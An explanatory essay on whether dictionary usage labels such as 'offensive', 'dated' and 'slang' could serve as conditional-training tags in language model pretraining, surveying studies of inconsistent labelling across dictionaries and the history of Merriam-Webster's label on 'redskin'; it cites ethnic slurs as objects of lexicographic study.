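# Dictionary usage labels as register annotations for language model pretraining

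## Usage labels, register and conditional training explained

A usage label is a short mark in a dictionary entry, such as *informal*, *dated* or *offensive*, that shows who uses a word, where, when or to what effect. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn their vocabulary from text that has almost no such labels. If developers added lexicographers' labels to that text, a model might learn what insulting, crude and outdated words mean without adopting them in its ordinary writing.

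The idea is based on how people learn a language. Someone who looks up *imbecile* in Merriam-Webster, the American dictionary, learns that it was once a clinical term for a person with a moderate intellectual disability. The label "dated, now offensive" also teaches the reader not to use it. Including the word does not endorse it, since Merriam-Webster's *How to Use the Dictionary* describes a dictionary's role as recording the language, not regulating it. Raw training text mostly lacks such labels. *Imbecile* appears in old medical reports, playground insults and articles on the history of psychiatry, and ordinary training pushes a model to reproduce all of these about as often as people wrote them.

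Lexicographers have issued such warnings for more than three centuries. Nuccorini's *'Words of caution'* traces them to 1678, when Edward Phillips put a dagger before hard words that readers should use "warily, and upon occasion only" or reject outright. Current dictionaries for learners of English as a foreign language contain equally blunt warnings. The *Oxford Advanced Learner's Dictionary* explains its *offensive* label and then adds, "You should not use these words." Nuccorini argues that learners need this guidance, particularly when they speak and write. This is the part of the analogy that matters for a model, because understanding an insult and refraining from producing it are separate skills.

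### What a label attaches to

A label often applies to only some senses of a word. Merriam-Webster's *Usage Labels* gives *breadbasket* the label *slang* in the sense "stomach" but not in the sense of a region that grows a country's grain. *Learn* is *nonstandard* in one sense and standard in the rest. A phrase can also have its own label, such as "sometimes vulgar" for *piss away*. The editors write that "No word, in fact, is invariably slang" and admit that they have no satisfactory objective test for slang, especially for a word out of context.

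The best source for exactly what each label covers is a data model, an abstract plan of a dictionary's parts and how they fit together. In OASIS's *Data Model for Lexicography Version 1.0* (2024), which is designed for dictionaries in computer applications, a label applies to whatever it is attached to. A label on an entry covers all senses of the headword, which may be one word or a longer expression. A label on a sense covers only that sense, not any subsenses that the editors have linked to it. Labels can also be attached to a single inflected form or a single pronunciation. OASIS (2025), the standards organisation behind the data model, announced in May of that year that its members had approved it as a full standard.

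So a program can read a dictionary that follows this data model and work out what each label applies to. But nothing on a web page marks which sense of *breadbasket* the writer meant. Anyone copying labels from a dictionary onto training text would first have to determine the sense of every occurrence of each labelled word.

### Oxford's twenty-two labels

Oxford Languages, the part of Oxford University Press that supplies dictionary data, lists the twenty-two labels it uses for English in *Labelling our datasets*. The list is ungrouped, but most of the labels fall roughly into the categories of time, formality, attitude and slang.

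| Group | Labels | One definition, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Time | archaic, dated, historical | *Dated*: old-fashioned, but in use within the last hundred years and perhaps still among older people |
| Formality | formal, informal, literary | *Informal*: for friends, family and online chat, not for work or serious writing such as news reports |
| Attitude | derogatory, offensive, euphemistic, humorous, ironic | *Euphemistic*: a polite or gentle way of referring to something unpleasant or embarrassing |
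| Slang | vulgar slang, military slang, nautical slang, rhyming slang, theatrical slang | *Vulgar slang*: crude words for body parts, bodily functions and sex |
| Other | dialect, figurative, non-standard, rare, technical, trademark | *Non-standard*: in common use, though some people feel it is bad English |

Oxford calls all of these "register labels", using the term broadly. In the narrower sense, a register label marks a level or manner of speech (formal, informal, literary, vulgar slang), so *archaic* and *trademark* are other kinds of usage label. Oxford lists region labels such as *Australian* and subject labels such as *Finance* separately.

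Most of the twenty-two labels do not warn against using a word. *Historical* marks words for things that belong to the past, such as serfs and suits of armour, while *technical* and *formal* describe where a word belongs. Nuccorini identifies only three labels with a negative connotation: *derogatory*, *offensive* and *vulgar slang*. Training a model to avoid every labelled word would therefore misuse the scheme. Much of the appeal of these labels is that they carry more information than a simple division into good and bad text.

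The two labels that matter most for insults are Oxford's *derogatory*, which describes the speaker's intent, and *offensive*, which describes the effect on the hearer. People use derogatory words "to be deliberately critical or insulting". Offensive words are likely to cause offence "whether the speaker intends it or not", and usually concern gender, sexuality, race or disability. Dictionary.com's guide to labels, *Disparaging, Offensive, Informal, Obsolete*, makes the same distinction but uses *disparaging* in place of *derogatory*. Its example of unintended offence is *Eskimo*, which many people use without knowing that many of those it refers to consider it a racist term. Not all dictionaries separate the labels this way. Merriam-Webster explains its *disparaging*, *offensive*, *obscene* and *vulgar* labels in one sentence that covers both intent and effect. For a system that writes to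 strangers, the label for effect is probably more useful, because a sentence can offend a reader even if nobody meant it as an insult.

The Dictionary.com guide also explains that *doofus* has no *disparaging* label because its editors think the definition already makes the insult plain. A missing label is therefore weak evidence that a word is harmless.

Oxford's reasons for labelling are similar to those behind the proposal for models. According to Oxford Languages' *Sensitivity Labelling*, the labels help customers filter and tailor content for their users. Oxford also argues there that a person who wants to know what an offensive word means should be able to find it, since "otherwise, they may not even realize it’s offensive". The same labels thus let a children's app hide an entry that an adult can still look up. Oxford's lexicographers also revisit sensitive vocabulary, including terms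 for mental health and race, and send customers the changes in dataset updates.

Oxford Languages already sells data to AI developers. Its *Language Data for AI* lists large language model training and content moderation among the uses of its data, and its *Lexical data for AI* offers datasets in more than fifty languages and names businesses that work with them. Neither page mentions a customer who has put the usage labels themselves into a model's training text.

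### Two meanings of "register"

Lexicographers usually use "register" to describe words, while corpus linguists, who study large collections of text, usually use it to describe whole documents. Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) use the document sense in *Register Always Matters*. They define registers as varieties of text whose character depends on the situation, and they use a scheme that sorts web pages into nine main registers, including how-to instructions, discussion forums, opinion, and song lyrics. They note that people in language technology more often call this *genre*.

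Risberg, Aedmaa and colleagues (2025), who compile Estonian dictionaries, warn in *The role of subjectivity in lexicography* that authors sometimes equate register and genre and sometimes distinguish them, and that the boundaries are fuzzy either way. In their own work, register is a scale from informal through neutral to formal, and they apply register labels to word meanings. They use genre to mean a type of text, such as a blog post.

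A document tag and a usage label can describe the same page differently. A news report may quote a slur, and a forum thread may go through a statute clause by clause. The tag "news" and the label *offensive* can both be correct for the same paragraph, but a model that learned only the tag would not have learned the label.

They are still related, which leads to a decent objection to the whole idea. Risberg and colleagues cite the lexicographer Michael Rundell, who holds that labels of this type belong on words "whose distribution across text types is in some way limited". On that view, *informal* summarises where a word turns up. The objection is that a model trained on both forums and statutes has already been exposed to that distribution, so it doesn't need the summary. Risberg and colleagues concede that real example sentences show usage much better than a label does. The objection looks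 strong for *informal* but weaker for *offensive*, because the people who take offence are often not the ones writing the text, and on a forum where everybody uses a slur, the slur looks like ordinary vocabulary. These judgements are based on the definitions, not on experimental results.

### Pretraining with and without tags

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then checks which token actually came next and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that this token would have had a higher probability. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. Multiplied together, the predictions give the probability of a whole text with tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on:

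p(text) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

The bar means "given". Training raises this number for the documents in the collection, and no term in it depends on whether a sentence is kind, polite or up to date.

Conditional training changes the input and leaves the procedure alone. Before the model sees a piece of text, the developers put a tag in front that states some property of it. An untagged sentence might be:

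> The punch caught him in the breadbasket.

With a dictionary label as its tag, it becomes:

> (slang) The punch caught him in the breadbasket.

The model now learns p(text | tag), the probability of the text given the tag:

p(text | tag) = p(x₁ | tag) × p(x₂ | tag, x₁) × p(x₃ | tag, x₁, x₂) × …

After training, whoever runs the model chooses the tag, and the model continues with the kind of text that used to follow it.

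Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, show how the tagged and untagged predictions fit together. Suppose a training collection mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. A model without tags has to guess from the preceding words which of the two it is in, and its prediction for the next token is a weighted average:

p(next token | context) = Σ p(next token | context, source) × p(source | context)

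The sum is over the possible sources, and the same arithmetic works for labels. As an invented example, suppose that after "The punch caught him in the", *breadbasket* has a probability of 5% in slang text and 0.1% in neutral text. If the context makes slang 10% likely, the untagged model gives the word a probability of 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.1%, or about 0.6%. If a few slangy sentences come first and raise that 10% to 80%, the word's probability rises to about 4%. Castillo and colleagues describe the problem as one of control, saying that the guess about the source "belongs to whoever writes the context". Under a neutral tag, the formula no longer includes that guess, and the word's probability would stay near 0.1%.

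The formula also shows that tags do not remove slang or insults from what the model has learned. Without a tag, the model may fall back on the average across styles. To keep labelled words out of its writing when nobody has asked for a particular style, someone has to supply the neutral tag by default or find another way to make the model behave as if the tag were there.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) describe the best-known version of the method for unwanted text in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. For offensive language, they split documents into sentences and scored each one with a toxicity classifier, a program that rates how rude or abusive a text is. They tagged sentences below a toxicity threshold as "good" and the rest as "bad". The model trained on both, but when generating text it always started from the "good" tag. Tagging individual sentences or lines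 worked substantially better than tagging whole documents. The aim was for the model to learn from undesirable text without imitating it, and toxic output fell sharply. The dictionary proposal would keep this method but replace the classifier's score with a lexicographer's judgement.

Developers have two more familiar options. They can filter out objectionable documents before training, but then the model also misses whatever else it could have learned from them. Or they can correct the model after pretraining by training it further on curated examples or human ratings, though Korbak and colleagues point out that large models are quite resistant to forgetting what they have learned.

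Castillo and colleagues point out that developers who pick a small set of tags by hand must restart training from scratch if they later want to steer the model by some other feature. Their own model avoids this by using 844 automatically derived features. Dictionary labels have the same problem, since they are also few and hand-picked. Oxford also revises its labels regularly, while a trained model keeps the labels it was trained on.

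### The missing experiment

No published pretraining run appears to have used lexicographers' labels as tags, though repeated searches, most recently in December 2026, were not exhaustive. Any judgment about whether such labels would work is therefore an inference from experiments that share some features of this approach.

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) scored raw text for safety and used the scores, rather than a lexicographer's judgment, to decide where to put warnings. It inserted a special warning token at random positions in each unsafe segment, amounting to 5% of the segment's length. It never put the token in safe text, so that the token would signal only unsafe content. The scores did not distinguish, for example, a *derogatory* sense from an *offensive* one.

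*Explain the Flag* (2026) uses dictionary labels to build three hate-speech vocabularies. It finds candidate terms through the tags for derogatory and insulting usage in the English, French and Greek editions of Wiktionary, the volunteer-written online dictionary. It keeps a term if at least one of its meanings counts as hate speech against a group, leaves out general-purpose insults, and describes every meaning, including harmless ones. The vocabularies are a reference for dealing with hate speech, and the paper does not attach them to a model's pretraining text.

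*Are BabyLMs Second Language Learners?* (2024) used dictionary entries in training. The researchers gave a small model the example sentence from a Wiktionary entry, with the defined word marked, and trained a second component to write out the definition. The task did not involve usage labels. They found no discernible difference in performance.

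## Comparisons of dictionaries: how consistently words are labelled

Almost every dictionary gives a different label to *frog* as a word for a French person. American Heritage labels it "offensive, slang", COBUILD, the Collins dictionary for learners of English, labels it "informal, offensive", and Longman labels it "taboo" and ends its definition with "Do not use this word." All three entries contain a warning, but a program that copied the labels into training text would attach three different tags to the same insult. Anyone planning to use such tags would first need to know how much of the disagreement is only wording.

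These entries come from *Labelling Food-Related Slang Terms for Nationalities in Learner's Dictionaries of English* (2023), Moruzan's study of 20 slang terms for the British, Scots, French, Italians and Germans. Moruzan took the terms from two slang dictionaries by Jonathon Green and looked each one up in the three dictionaries above and in Oxford, Cambridge and Macmillan. Her table has 20 rows, one of them a repeat. Seven terms have a label in all six dictionaries, five have none in any, and the other eight rows are mixed. Some labels are missing because the dictionaries omit the slang sense. For *pretzel* and *sausage*, all six list only the food.

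Moruzan concludes that there is "no true consistency" in the labelling, and none of the seven terms has the same labels in all six dictionaries. But the dictionaries agree on six of the seven terms about whether to warn of an insult, in either the label or the definition. They all warn about *frog*, *kraut*, *boche*, *pommie* and a group of insults involving porridge, and none of them warns about *scotch*. They differ only on *limey*, which has a warning in COBUILD, Longman and Oxford but not in Cambridge, Macmillan or American Heritage. This is an easy test, because Moruzan picked words that Green classes as ethnic insults. Still, it suggests that most of the variation for these terms comes from the choice of label.

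### Ethnic slurs in larger samples

The oldest of these comparisons, Norri (2000), looked at derogatory words in seven British and three American dictionaries. Norri found that the dictionaries consistently gave words for nationality, race and culture some negative label or comment, and thought this was because people find such words particularly insulting. *Don't Use This Word* (Pettini, 2023) reports a similar pattern.

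Pettini looked up 281 English ethnic slurs from a Wikipedia list in the online versions of three learners' dictionaries: Longman, Macmillan and the *Oxford Advanced Learner's Dictionary*. Each had entries for between 99 and 115 of the words, though many of those entries covered only unrelated senses. Longman treated 49 of the words as slurs, Oxford 48 and Macmillan 45, with 30 words common to all three. So at least a third of the slurs in each dictionary were missing or unmarked in at least one of the others. *Gipsy*, for example, had a warning in Macmillan and Oxford but none in Longman.

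*The Language of Ethnic Conflict in English Online Lexicography* (Pettini, 2023) repeated the exercise with 285 slurs and a general dictionary, the *Oxford Dictionary of English*, as it appeared on Lexico.com, a free website that closed in 2022. The dictionary listed 227 of the words, gave 179 of them a sense relating to ethnicity or nationality, and marked 146 as slurs, about three times as many as any of the learners' dictionaries. It gave no ethnic sense for *coconut* and *banana*, which Wikipedia lists as insults for Latinos and Asian people, so labels copied from it would not mark those uses as insults.

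Of the 146 slurs, 133 had a label for intent or effect. Oxford's editors marked 76 of these *offensive*, 50 *derogatory*, only six as both, and one, *gringo*, "derogatory and humorous". They marked *Kraut* as *derogatory*, while Oxford's dictionary for learners marks it "taboo, offensive". Both labels can be right, because Oxford distinguishes between intent and effect. But most ethnic slurs are surely both derogatory and offensive, and if editors normally choose one label, a word marked only *derogatory* may still be offensive.

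The choice can also have little to do with intent or effect. Pettini describes a study by Henderson (2003) of slurs for black and white Americans in five dictionaries. Merriam-Webster's online *Collegiate* tended to use *offensive* for words aimed at black people and *disparaging* for words aimed at white people. A model trained on those two labels as separate tags might learn mainly which group an insult targets.

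### Old words

Insults are probably the easiest words to label consistently, since editors have strong reasons to mark them. In *Temporal Labels and Specifications in Monolingual English Dictionaries*, Norri (2022) examined 25 less sensitive words that sound old or refer to things from the past, such as *damsel*, *yonder*, *codpiece* and *shilling*. He looked them up in 21 dictionaries: five learners' dictionaries, five American collegiate dictionaries (mid-sized works for students, offices and families), five British and five American general dictionaries, and the *Oxford English Dictionary*. He counted comments in definitions as well as labels, so a dictionary that wrote "in the past" in its definition of *codpiece* counted as marking the word.

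With 25 words and five dictionaries, each group has 125 possible entries. Norri reports the number of unmarked entries, and the other figures follow from his tables.

| Group of five dictionaries | Entries found, out of 125 | Entries with no label or comment | Share unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners' | 66 | 0 | 0% |
| American collegiate | 108 | 58 | 54% |
| British general | 122 | 12 | 10% |
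| American general | 115 | 52 | 45% |

The five learners' dictionaries never list any of the 25 words without a label, partly because they omit some of them. Six of the words, including *fourscore* and *grimalkin*, are in none of the five. The editors concentrate on current English and seem to mark every old word they keep.

Among the American general dictionaries, three works of purely American origin account for 49 of the 52 unmarked entries. The other two are based on British dictionaries and use labels freely. Merriam-Webster's *Unabridged* has a time label on only one of the 25 words. It is built on *Webster's Third* of 1961, whose editor, Philip Gove, saw little need for labels where quotations already showed how people used a word. A missing label in that dictionary therefore carries almost no information, while in a learners' dictionary it is reasonable evidence that a word is in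 current use. Software that merged the two sources and treated every missing label as "neutral" would ignore this difference.

*Hearken* shows how the labels differ when editors do use them. Among the learners' dictionaries, Cambridge, Longman and Macmillan label it *literary*, Oxford labels it *old-fashioned*, and COBUILD leaves the word out. Macmillan's label is close in meaning to Oxford's, though, because Macmillan explains *literary* as "old but still used in some kinds of creative writing". Norri cites the lexicographer Noel Osselton, who complained decades ago that *literary* in dictionaries really refers to older literature.

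Some of the variation also comes from grammar. The learners' dictionaries cover only *hearken to something*. Four of the five collegiate dictionaries have a separate entry for *hearken something*, with a direct object, and all four label it *archaic*. Three of those four leave *hearken to something* unlabelled. A single label for *hearken* would lose a distinction that these editors made deliberately.

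### Where "dated" ends and "archaic" begins

Few labels for a word's age refer to dates, which makes them hard to compare across dictionaries. Oxford Languages' hundred-year limit for *dated* is an exception. The *Oxford Advanced Learner's Dictionary* separates words "passing out of current use" (*old-fashioned*) from words no longer in current use (*old use*), but gives no number of years for either. Cambridge explains *old-fashioned* as "not used in modern English" but adds that older people may use such words, which Norri finds almost contradictory.

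*Problems of Usage Labelling in English Lexicography* (Sakwa, 2011) examines a Longman dictionary that used *old-fashioned* for words used earlier in "this century" and *old use* for words used in earlier centuries. Sakwa's reference list gives the 1987 edition. Read literally, these definitions would have changed the label of a word that died out in the 1950s from *old-fashioned* to *old use* when the century ended, with no change in how anyone spoke. Sakwa also found that the *World Book Dictionary* described *archaic* and *obsolete* so similarly that she could not see the difference.

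Labels can also distinguish an old word (*archaic*) from a word for an old thing (*historical*). Osselton's classification, which Norri uses, separates the two and has eight types of old word. Three Oxford dictionaries label *trencher*, a wooden plate, *historical*. The *Oxford English Dictionary* labels it both *archaic* and *historical*, and Encarta's dictionary labels it *archaic*, although its definition also includes "formerly". The distinction matters if the aim is to control a model's default output, because *trencher* is appropriate in a description of a medieval meal, whereas "gladly" is usually a better choice than *fain*.

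It can even be unclear whether the thing a word names is still in use. Ten of Norri's dictionaries give no period for *crinoline*, and others place it in the nineteenth century. According to the *Oxford English Dictionary*, the garment was most popular then, but people may still wear a smaller version under a wedding dress.

Age labels are probably the easiest to replace with measurement. Norri recommends using large computerised text collections to judge how far a word has fallen out of use. Developers with dated text could count a word's occurrences by decade and set their own threshold, using dictionaries only to identify the sense.

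### Rival classifications

Dictionaries disagree partly because their editors have different lists of labels to choose from. Vrbinc and Vrbinc (2015), in *Diasystematic Information in the "Big Five"*, compared the five leading British learners' dictionaries and found only seven labels common to all of them: *approving*, *disapproving*, *formal*, *humorous*, *informal*, *literary* and *old-fashioned*. All but Longman had *offensive*, only Oxford and Cambridge had *slang*, and only Oxford and Longman had *taboo*.

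This explains much of the difference in how the two dictionaries label *frog*. On these lists, Longman's editors had no *offensive* label, so *taboo* was the strongest warning they could give, while COBUILD's editors had no *slang* label, so *informal* was the nearest choice.

Moruzan's COBUILD column has the labels *slang* and *derogatory* for several words, but neither is on COBUILD's own list of labels. The Collins website shows entries from several dictionaries together, which is one reason Pettini left Collins out of her study of learners' dictionaries. Moruzan's column probably mixes the learners' dictionary with a larger one, so some of the inconsistencies she reports may be differences between two kinds of dictionary.

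Theorists also disagree about how to classify usage labels. Of the four well-known classifications that Vrbinc and Vrbinc set out, Jackson's has seven types, Landau's eight, Atkins and Rundell's nine, and Hausmann's eleven. The labels that dictionaries give *frog* fall into these types as follows, with Hausmann's technical terms paraphrased.

| Classification | *informal* | *slang* | *taboo* | *offensive* |
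|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson | formality | status | status | effect |
| Landau | style or register | slang | restricted or taboo usage | insult |
| Atkins and Rundell | register | slang and jargon | offensive terms | attitude |
| Hausmann | register | social group | social group | attitude |

All four schemes classify *taboo* and *offensive* as different types of label, so Longman's and COBUILD's labels for *frog* do not formally mark the same thing. Landau's *taboo* category is for sexual and scatological words, which would exclude an insult based on frogs' legs. But Longman's definition of *taboo* covers any word that people should avoid because it is "very rude or offensive".

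For ethnic slurs, Longman's *taboo* and Macmillan's *offensive* are nearly interchangeable. Pettini counted the labels on these words and found that *taboo* accounted for 31 of the 33 labels in Longman and *offensive* for 36 of the 37 in Macmillan. Translating labels is harder for other words, because Longman also uses *taboo* for swearing. COBUILD uses *offensive* and *very offensive* for words that insult people, and *rude* and *very rude* for words like *bloody*. A developer could merge COBUILD's categories to match Longman's, but could not split Longman's *taboo* without going through the words again.

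### Several dimensions in one slot

Sakwa's examples from six dictionaries show how labels overlap, though her study gives no totals. *Arse* was "impolite" in Macmillan, "slang" in *World Book*, "slightly taboo, slang" in Cambridge, "taboo, slang" in Oxford's learners' dictionary and "now coarse slang" in the *New Shorter Oxford*. Longman noted only that the word is British. *Coolie*, for an unskilled worker in Asia, was "old-fashioned taboo" in Oxford's learners' dictionary, "offensive" in Macmillan, "old-fashioned" in Longman, "dated" in *World Book* and "now rare or obsolete" in the *New Shorter Oxford*. Sakwa asks which label readers should take as correct when all the dictionaries disagree.

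The dictionaries may disagree less about *coolie* than she thinks, because their labels cover two separate things, age and offence. Four of the five mark the word as old, and Macmillan has no label for its age. Two mark it as offensive, and the other three have no label for offence. None of these labels contradict each other, but the missing ones are hard to interpret. If an entry is marked only *old-fashioned*, the editors may have thought the word harmless, or they may have had room for one label and chosen age. The difference matters a lot for a model's default output, because *coolie* is a slur, whereas a word that is only quaint might be fine in a story.

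Some of these differences may also be due to the dictionaries' publication dates. The editions in Sakwa's reference list run from 1963 to 1995, and attitudes to such words changed a lot in that period.

Qualified labels are a further complication. Sakwa cites "slightly formal" for *recuperate* and "usually disapproving" for *outlandish*, and asks what a reader should do with a word that is slightly formal. Pettini found that 18 of the 50 slurs marked *derogatory* in the *Oxford Dictionary of English*, including *limey*, had the qualified label "mainly derogatory" or "often derogatory". A binary tag would lose the qualifier, which may be the most accurate part of the entry.

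### Unpublished criteria

When two dictionaries label a word differently, outsiders usually can't find out what each set of editors was looking for. Sakwa found that the Cambridge dictionary listed its labels without defining them. Other dictionaries used labels missing from their own lists, such as *vulgar* in *World Book* and *nonstandard* in Longman. According to Brewer, whom Norri cites, no version of the *Oxford English Dictionary* had ever included a full list of its labels or explained the principles behind them.

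Dictionaries that define their labels don't always apply them consistently either. The *Oxford Advanced Learner's Dictionary* gives *bloody* as an example of its *taboo* label, but Nuccorini found the online entry labelled "offensive, slang" instead. Vrbinc and Vrbinc found that lists of labels differed between the printed, disc and online versions of the same dictionary. Anyone building a training set from labels would need to record the dictionary's exact version as well as its title.

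Lexicographers use personal judgement where criteria don't settle how to label a word. Moruzan quotes Landau's view that they have to rely on their own experience, tempered by their own moral views, "whether consciously or not". So it is hard to say why Cambridge has no warning on *limey*. Its editors may have decided that the word no longer hurts anyone, or they may never have considered it.

### Warnings inside definitions

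Some entries that lack a warning label mark the word in the definition instead. Longman's definitions mark all 49 of the slurs that Pettini found there, but only 33 of the entries have a warning label. A program that read only the label field would miss the other 16, or about a third. It would miss 18% of the slurs in Macmillan, about a tenth in Oxford's learners' dictionary and 9% in the *Oxford Dictionary of English*.

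Human readers can make the same mistake. Sakwa complains that two dictionaries fail to label a slur for Italians, Spaniards and Portuguese, but the definition she quotes begins "a very offensive word". She doesn't say which dictionary it comes from, so it may not be one of the two.

Van der Meer, in *On Connotation, Denotation and All That* (2008), argues that dictionaries should put warnings in definitions and largely drop labels. Five learners' dictionaries define the most notorious English slur for black people as, in effect, "a black person" plus a warning that the word is "offensive", and none explains what the offence is. Van der Meer objects that this treats the insult as an addition to a neutral meaning, when people who use the slur are also expressing the belief that black people are inferior. On this view, a label in the margin gives too little prominence to the most important part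 of the meaning.

On this account, a full definition would include the speaker's intent, the likely effect, the group the word refers to, the prejudice behind it and the people who hold that prejudice, identified with a phrase such as "as believed by". Van der Meer points out that the Oxford entry for *whitey* mentions that black people use it, while the entry for the corresponding slur against black people does not mention white speakers.

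There are practical reasons too. Dictionary users tend to ignore labels, especially abbreviated ones, and no manageable set of labels could express everything editors need to convey. For instance, no single label covers Oxford's explanation that *babe* usually expresses affection but that some people find it offensive when a man says it to a woman he doesn't know. Longman labelled *member*, in the sense of "penis", as *formal*, while Oxford's longer explanation gave the reason for choosing the word, which is to avoid saying *penis*.

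A sentence describing a word's usage is a serious alternative to a tag for training a model. A language model can read "offensive when a man says it to a woman he doesn't know", which contains conditions that a one-word tag leaves out. But a tag is short, and a developer can count it, filter by it and switch it on or off when the model writes. The two are not hard to combine, because definitions of slurs are highly formulaic. Pettini found that 88% of Longman's followed one pattern, roughly "an offensive word for someone from" a given country, and a simple text search could turn most of those into labels. Recovering van der Meer's fuller information would be much harder, since most dictionaries never included it.

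### Different readers, different labels

Not everyone regards variation as a fault. Norri cites Ptaszynski (2010), who argues that research on labelling has paid too much attention to the types of label and too little to what a dictionary's users need and can do. If labels are meant for particular readers, a learners' dictionary and a scholarly one should label words differently. Osselton also accepted such differences and added that a pocket dictionary of basic vocabulary could do without labels.

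Norri's figures partly support this. Learners have to write and speak English without a native speaker's instincts, and learners' dictionaries label every old word they include. General dictionaries mainly help people to read, and someone who meets *orison* in a poem can usually tell that it is old. A dictionary's national audience also matters. *Elementary school* is outdated in Britain but ordinary in the United States, so American editors have little reason to label it as old.

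But audience can't explain differences between dictionaries for the same readers. The learners' dictionaries are all for the same students, yet *raiment* is labelled *literary* in three of them and *old use* in the other two. Norri concludes that even among works with a similar audience, labels often differ "rather unaccountably". Ptaszynski, whom Sakwa also cites, blames such problems on the lack of a firm theoretical basis for labelling. This is compatible with his point about readers, because differences between dictionaries should have good reasons, and many currently have no stated reason.

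Usage labels for pretraining have to guide a model's writing, as they guide a learner's, but they also have to cover far more rare and old vocabulary than any learner meets. No dictionary in these studies does both. The learners' dictionaries give the fullest warnings but cover the fewest words, and the large general dictionaries often include the rarer words without any warning.

### Building a common scale

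A conversion table could handle much of the variation. *Disparaging* and *derogatory* are near-synonyms, as are *impolite* and *not polite*, and the *technical*, *specialized* and *specialist* of three learners' dictionaries. Other conflicts disappear if age, formality and offence become separate fields. *Frog* would then be informal and offensive, whatever names the dictionaries use for those values. Moruzan prefers the simpler remedy of giving each word one label. That might help a learner in a hurry, but editors would have to choose between "old" and "offensive" for *coolie*, and the confusion arose from such choices.

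Each field would also need a "not stated" value, separate from "neutral". The choice between them for an unlabelled word would depend on the dictionary's labelling practice, since a missing label does not mean the same thing in a learners' dictionary as in Merriam-Webster's *Unabridged*.

Severity is harder to convert. Macmillan labels *Pommie* "slightly insulting", while Longman labels it "offensive". The editors may disagree about the word, or one dictionary may just qualify its labels more often. A scale with two or three steps might work despite such differences, but a finer one would probably record house style.

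In the remaining cases, the editors seem to have reached different conclusions. The dictionaries split three to three on *Limey*. They also disagree on *gipsy*, and the *Oxford Dictionary of English* notes that some people consider the word derogatory or offensive, although it remains the most widely used term for the community among English speakers. The same dictionary labels *rosbif*, a French name for the English, "informal" and "humorous", while Macmillan's entry adds that it is insulting. *Antiquated* is "usually disapproving" in Oxford's learners' dictionary and *archaic* in the *New Shorter Oxford*, while Sakwa's other four dictionaries treat it as an ordinary word.

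A conversion table cannot settle these disagreements. A developer could follow one dictionary throughout, which would be consistent but would also adopt its editors' opinions. Or the tag could record the disagreement, for example that three of six dictionaries warn against *limey*. Such a count would need care, because dictionaries are not independent of one another. In Norri's sample, four of the five collegiate dictionaries are abridgements of larger American works, and Encarta's entry for *trencher* appears in three of his dictionaries with the same doubtful label.

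## The historical record: how labels change with attitudes

Lexicographers disagree with their predecessors as well as with their rivals. Merriam-Webster's editors first put a warning on *redskin*, a word for a Native American, in 1898. Their successors dropped the warning, restored it decades later and then strengthened it. This history is unusually well documented because Washington's football team was called the Redskins until 2020. Mother Jones' *"Often Contemptuous" and "Usually Offensive"* (2013) traced the label through successive editions. For Defector's *The Annotated History Of A Slur*, the journalist Stefan Fatsis searched the company's files for the reasons behind the label.

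| Year | Merriam-Webster dictionary | Label on *redskin* |
|---|---|---|
| 1898 | *Collegiate*, first edition | often contemptuous |
| 1909 and 1934 | Unabridged *New International* | none |
| 1961 | *Webster's Third*, unabridged | usually taken to be offensive |
| 1983 | *Collegiate*, ninth edition | usually taken to be offensive |
| 2003 | *Collegiate*, eleventh edition | usually offensive |
| 2009 | *Learner's Dictionary* | informal, offensive, plus a note that the word "should be avoided" |

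These dictionaries have different readers, which may account for some of the variation. But even within the *Collegiate*, the word had no label for the 73 years between "often contemptuous" and the 1983 warning. The small change in 2003 matters because "usually taken to be offensive" describes what other people think of the word, while "usually offensive" is the editors' own judgement.

Fatsis suggests that the first label disappeared because white Americans no longer saw Native Americans as enemies and now encountered them mainly in Westerns, advertisements and sports mascots. Merriam-Webster's editors wrote entries from slips of paper with quotations from published sources, and in those sources the word looked harmless. Mother Jones also offers the explanation that print dictionaries were always short of space. Lack of space may have contributed, but *Webster's Third* included a warning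 in 1961.

The files also contain some of the evidence behind the 1983 label. In 1977 a Merriam-Webster editor, Mairé Weir Kay, wanted to leave *redskin* out of a school dictionary as a "smear word". Her colleague Dan Hopkins thought it differed significantly in intent from slurs for other groups, but agreed to drop it. That December Joyce Brunette wrote to the company that "we do not refer to ourselves as redskins" and called the word abusive. In 1980 Bert Samqua, an editor at the Seminole Tribe of Florida's newspaper, asked Merriam-Webster to explain that the word was "usually taken to be offensive". A stamp on the slip with this request shows that editors used it for the 1983 *Collegiate*, which uses that exact label.

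So some of the evidence for the label came from the people the word referred to rather than from published text. This matters for the objection that a model can learn a word's standing from where it appears. Merriam-Webster's editors had decades of quotations to work from, and for much of that time they saw no reason to warn readers.

### The dispute over *Webster's Third*

*Webster's Third* is better known for the labels it lacked. Gove, its editor, even dropped the label *colloquial*, and many reviewers wanted an authority that would tell readers which usages were wrong. An article in *The Atlantic* called the dictionary a "calamity" and "a scandal and a disaster". Bergen Evans defended it in the same magazine in 1962. In *But what's a dictionary for?*, he argued, as Merriam-Webster still does, that a dictionary records usage and does not regulate it.

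Gove's restraint has some merit. Quick and Dirty Tips' *How Webster's Screwed Up* argues that usage labels tend to be too categorical and that editors have sometimes used them against words they disliked. One example is *high tech*, which the *American Heritage Dictionary* labels *informal* although it would not seem out of place in a White House address.

But the principle of recording usage doesn't settle which words are offensive, because editors still have to decide whose reactions to record. The linguist Geoffrey Nunberg made this point in *When Slang Becomes a Slur*, a June 2014 essay for *The Atlantic*. In *Webster's Third*, Gove's editors warned readers about the most notorious slurs for Black, Chinese and Jewish people, but not about *gook*, *wetback*, *pansy* or *white trash*. Nunberg thinks these words were already harmful in 1961, but that lexicographers, like almost everyone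 else, could not imagine how the words would affect the people they targeted.

Nunberg was writing about a case in which he had testified. The Trademark Trial and Appeal Board had to decide whether *redskin* was disparaging when the football team registered its name in 1967. The team's side pointed out that dictionaries of the time had no warning about the word, and argued that it had been just a "robust informal synonym" for *American Indian*.

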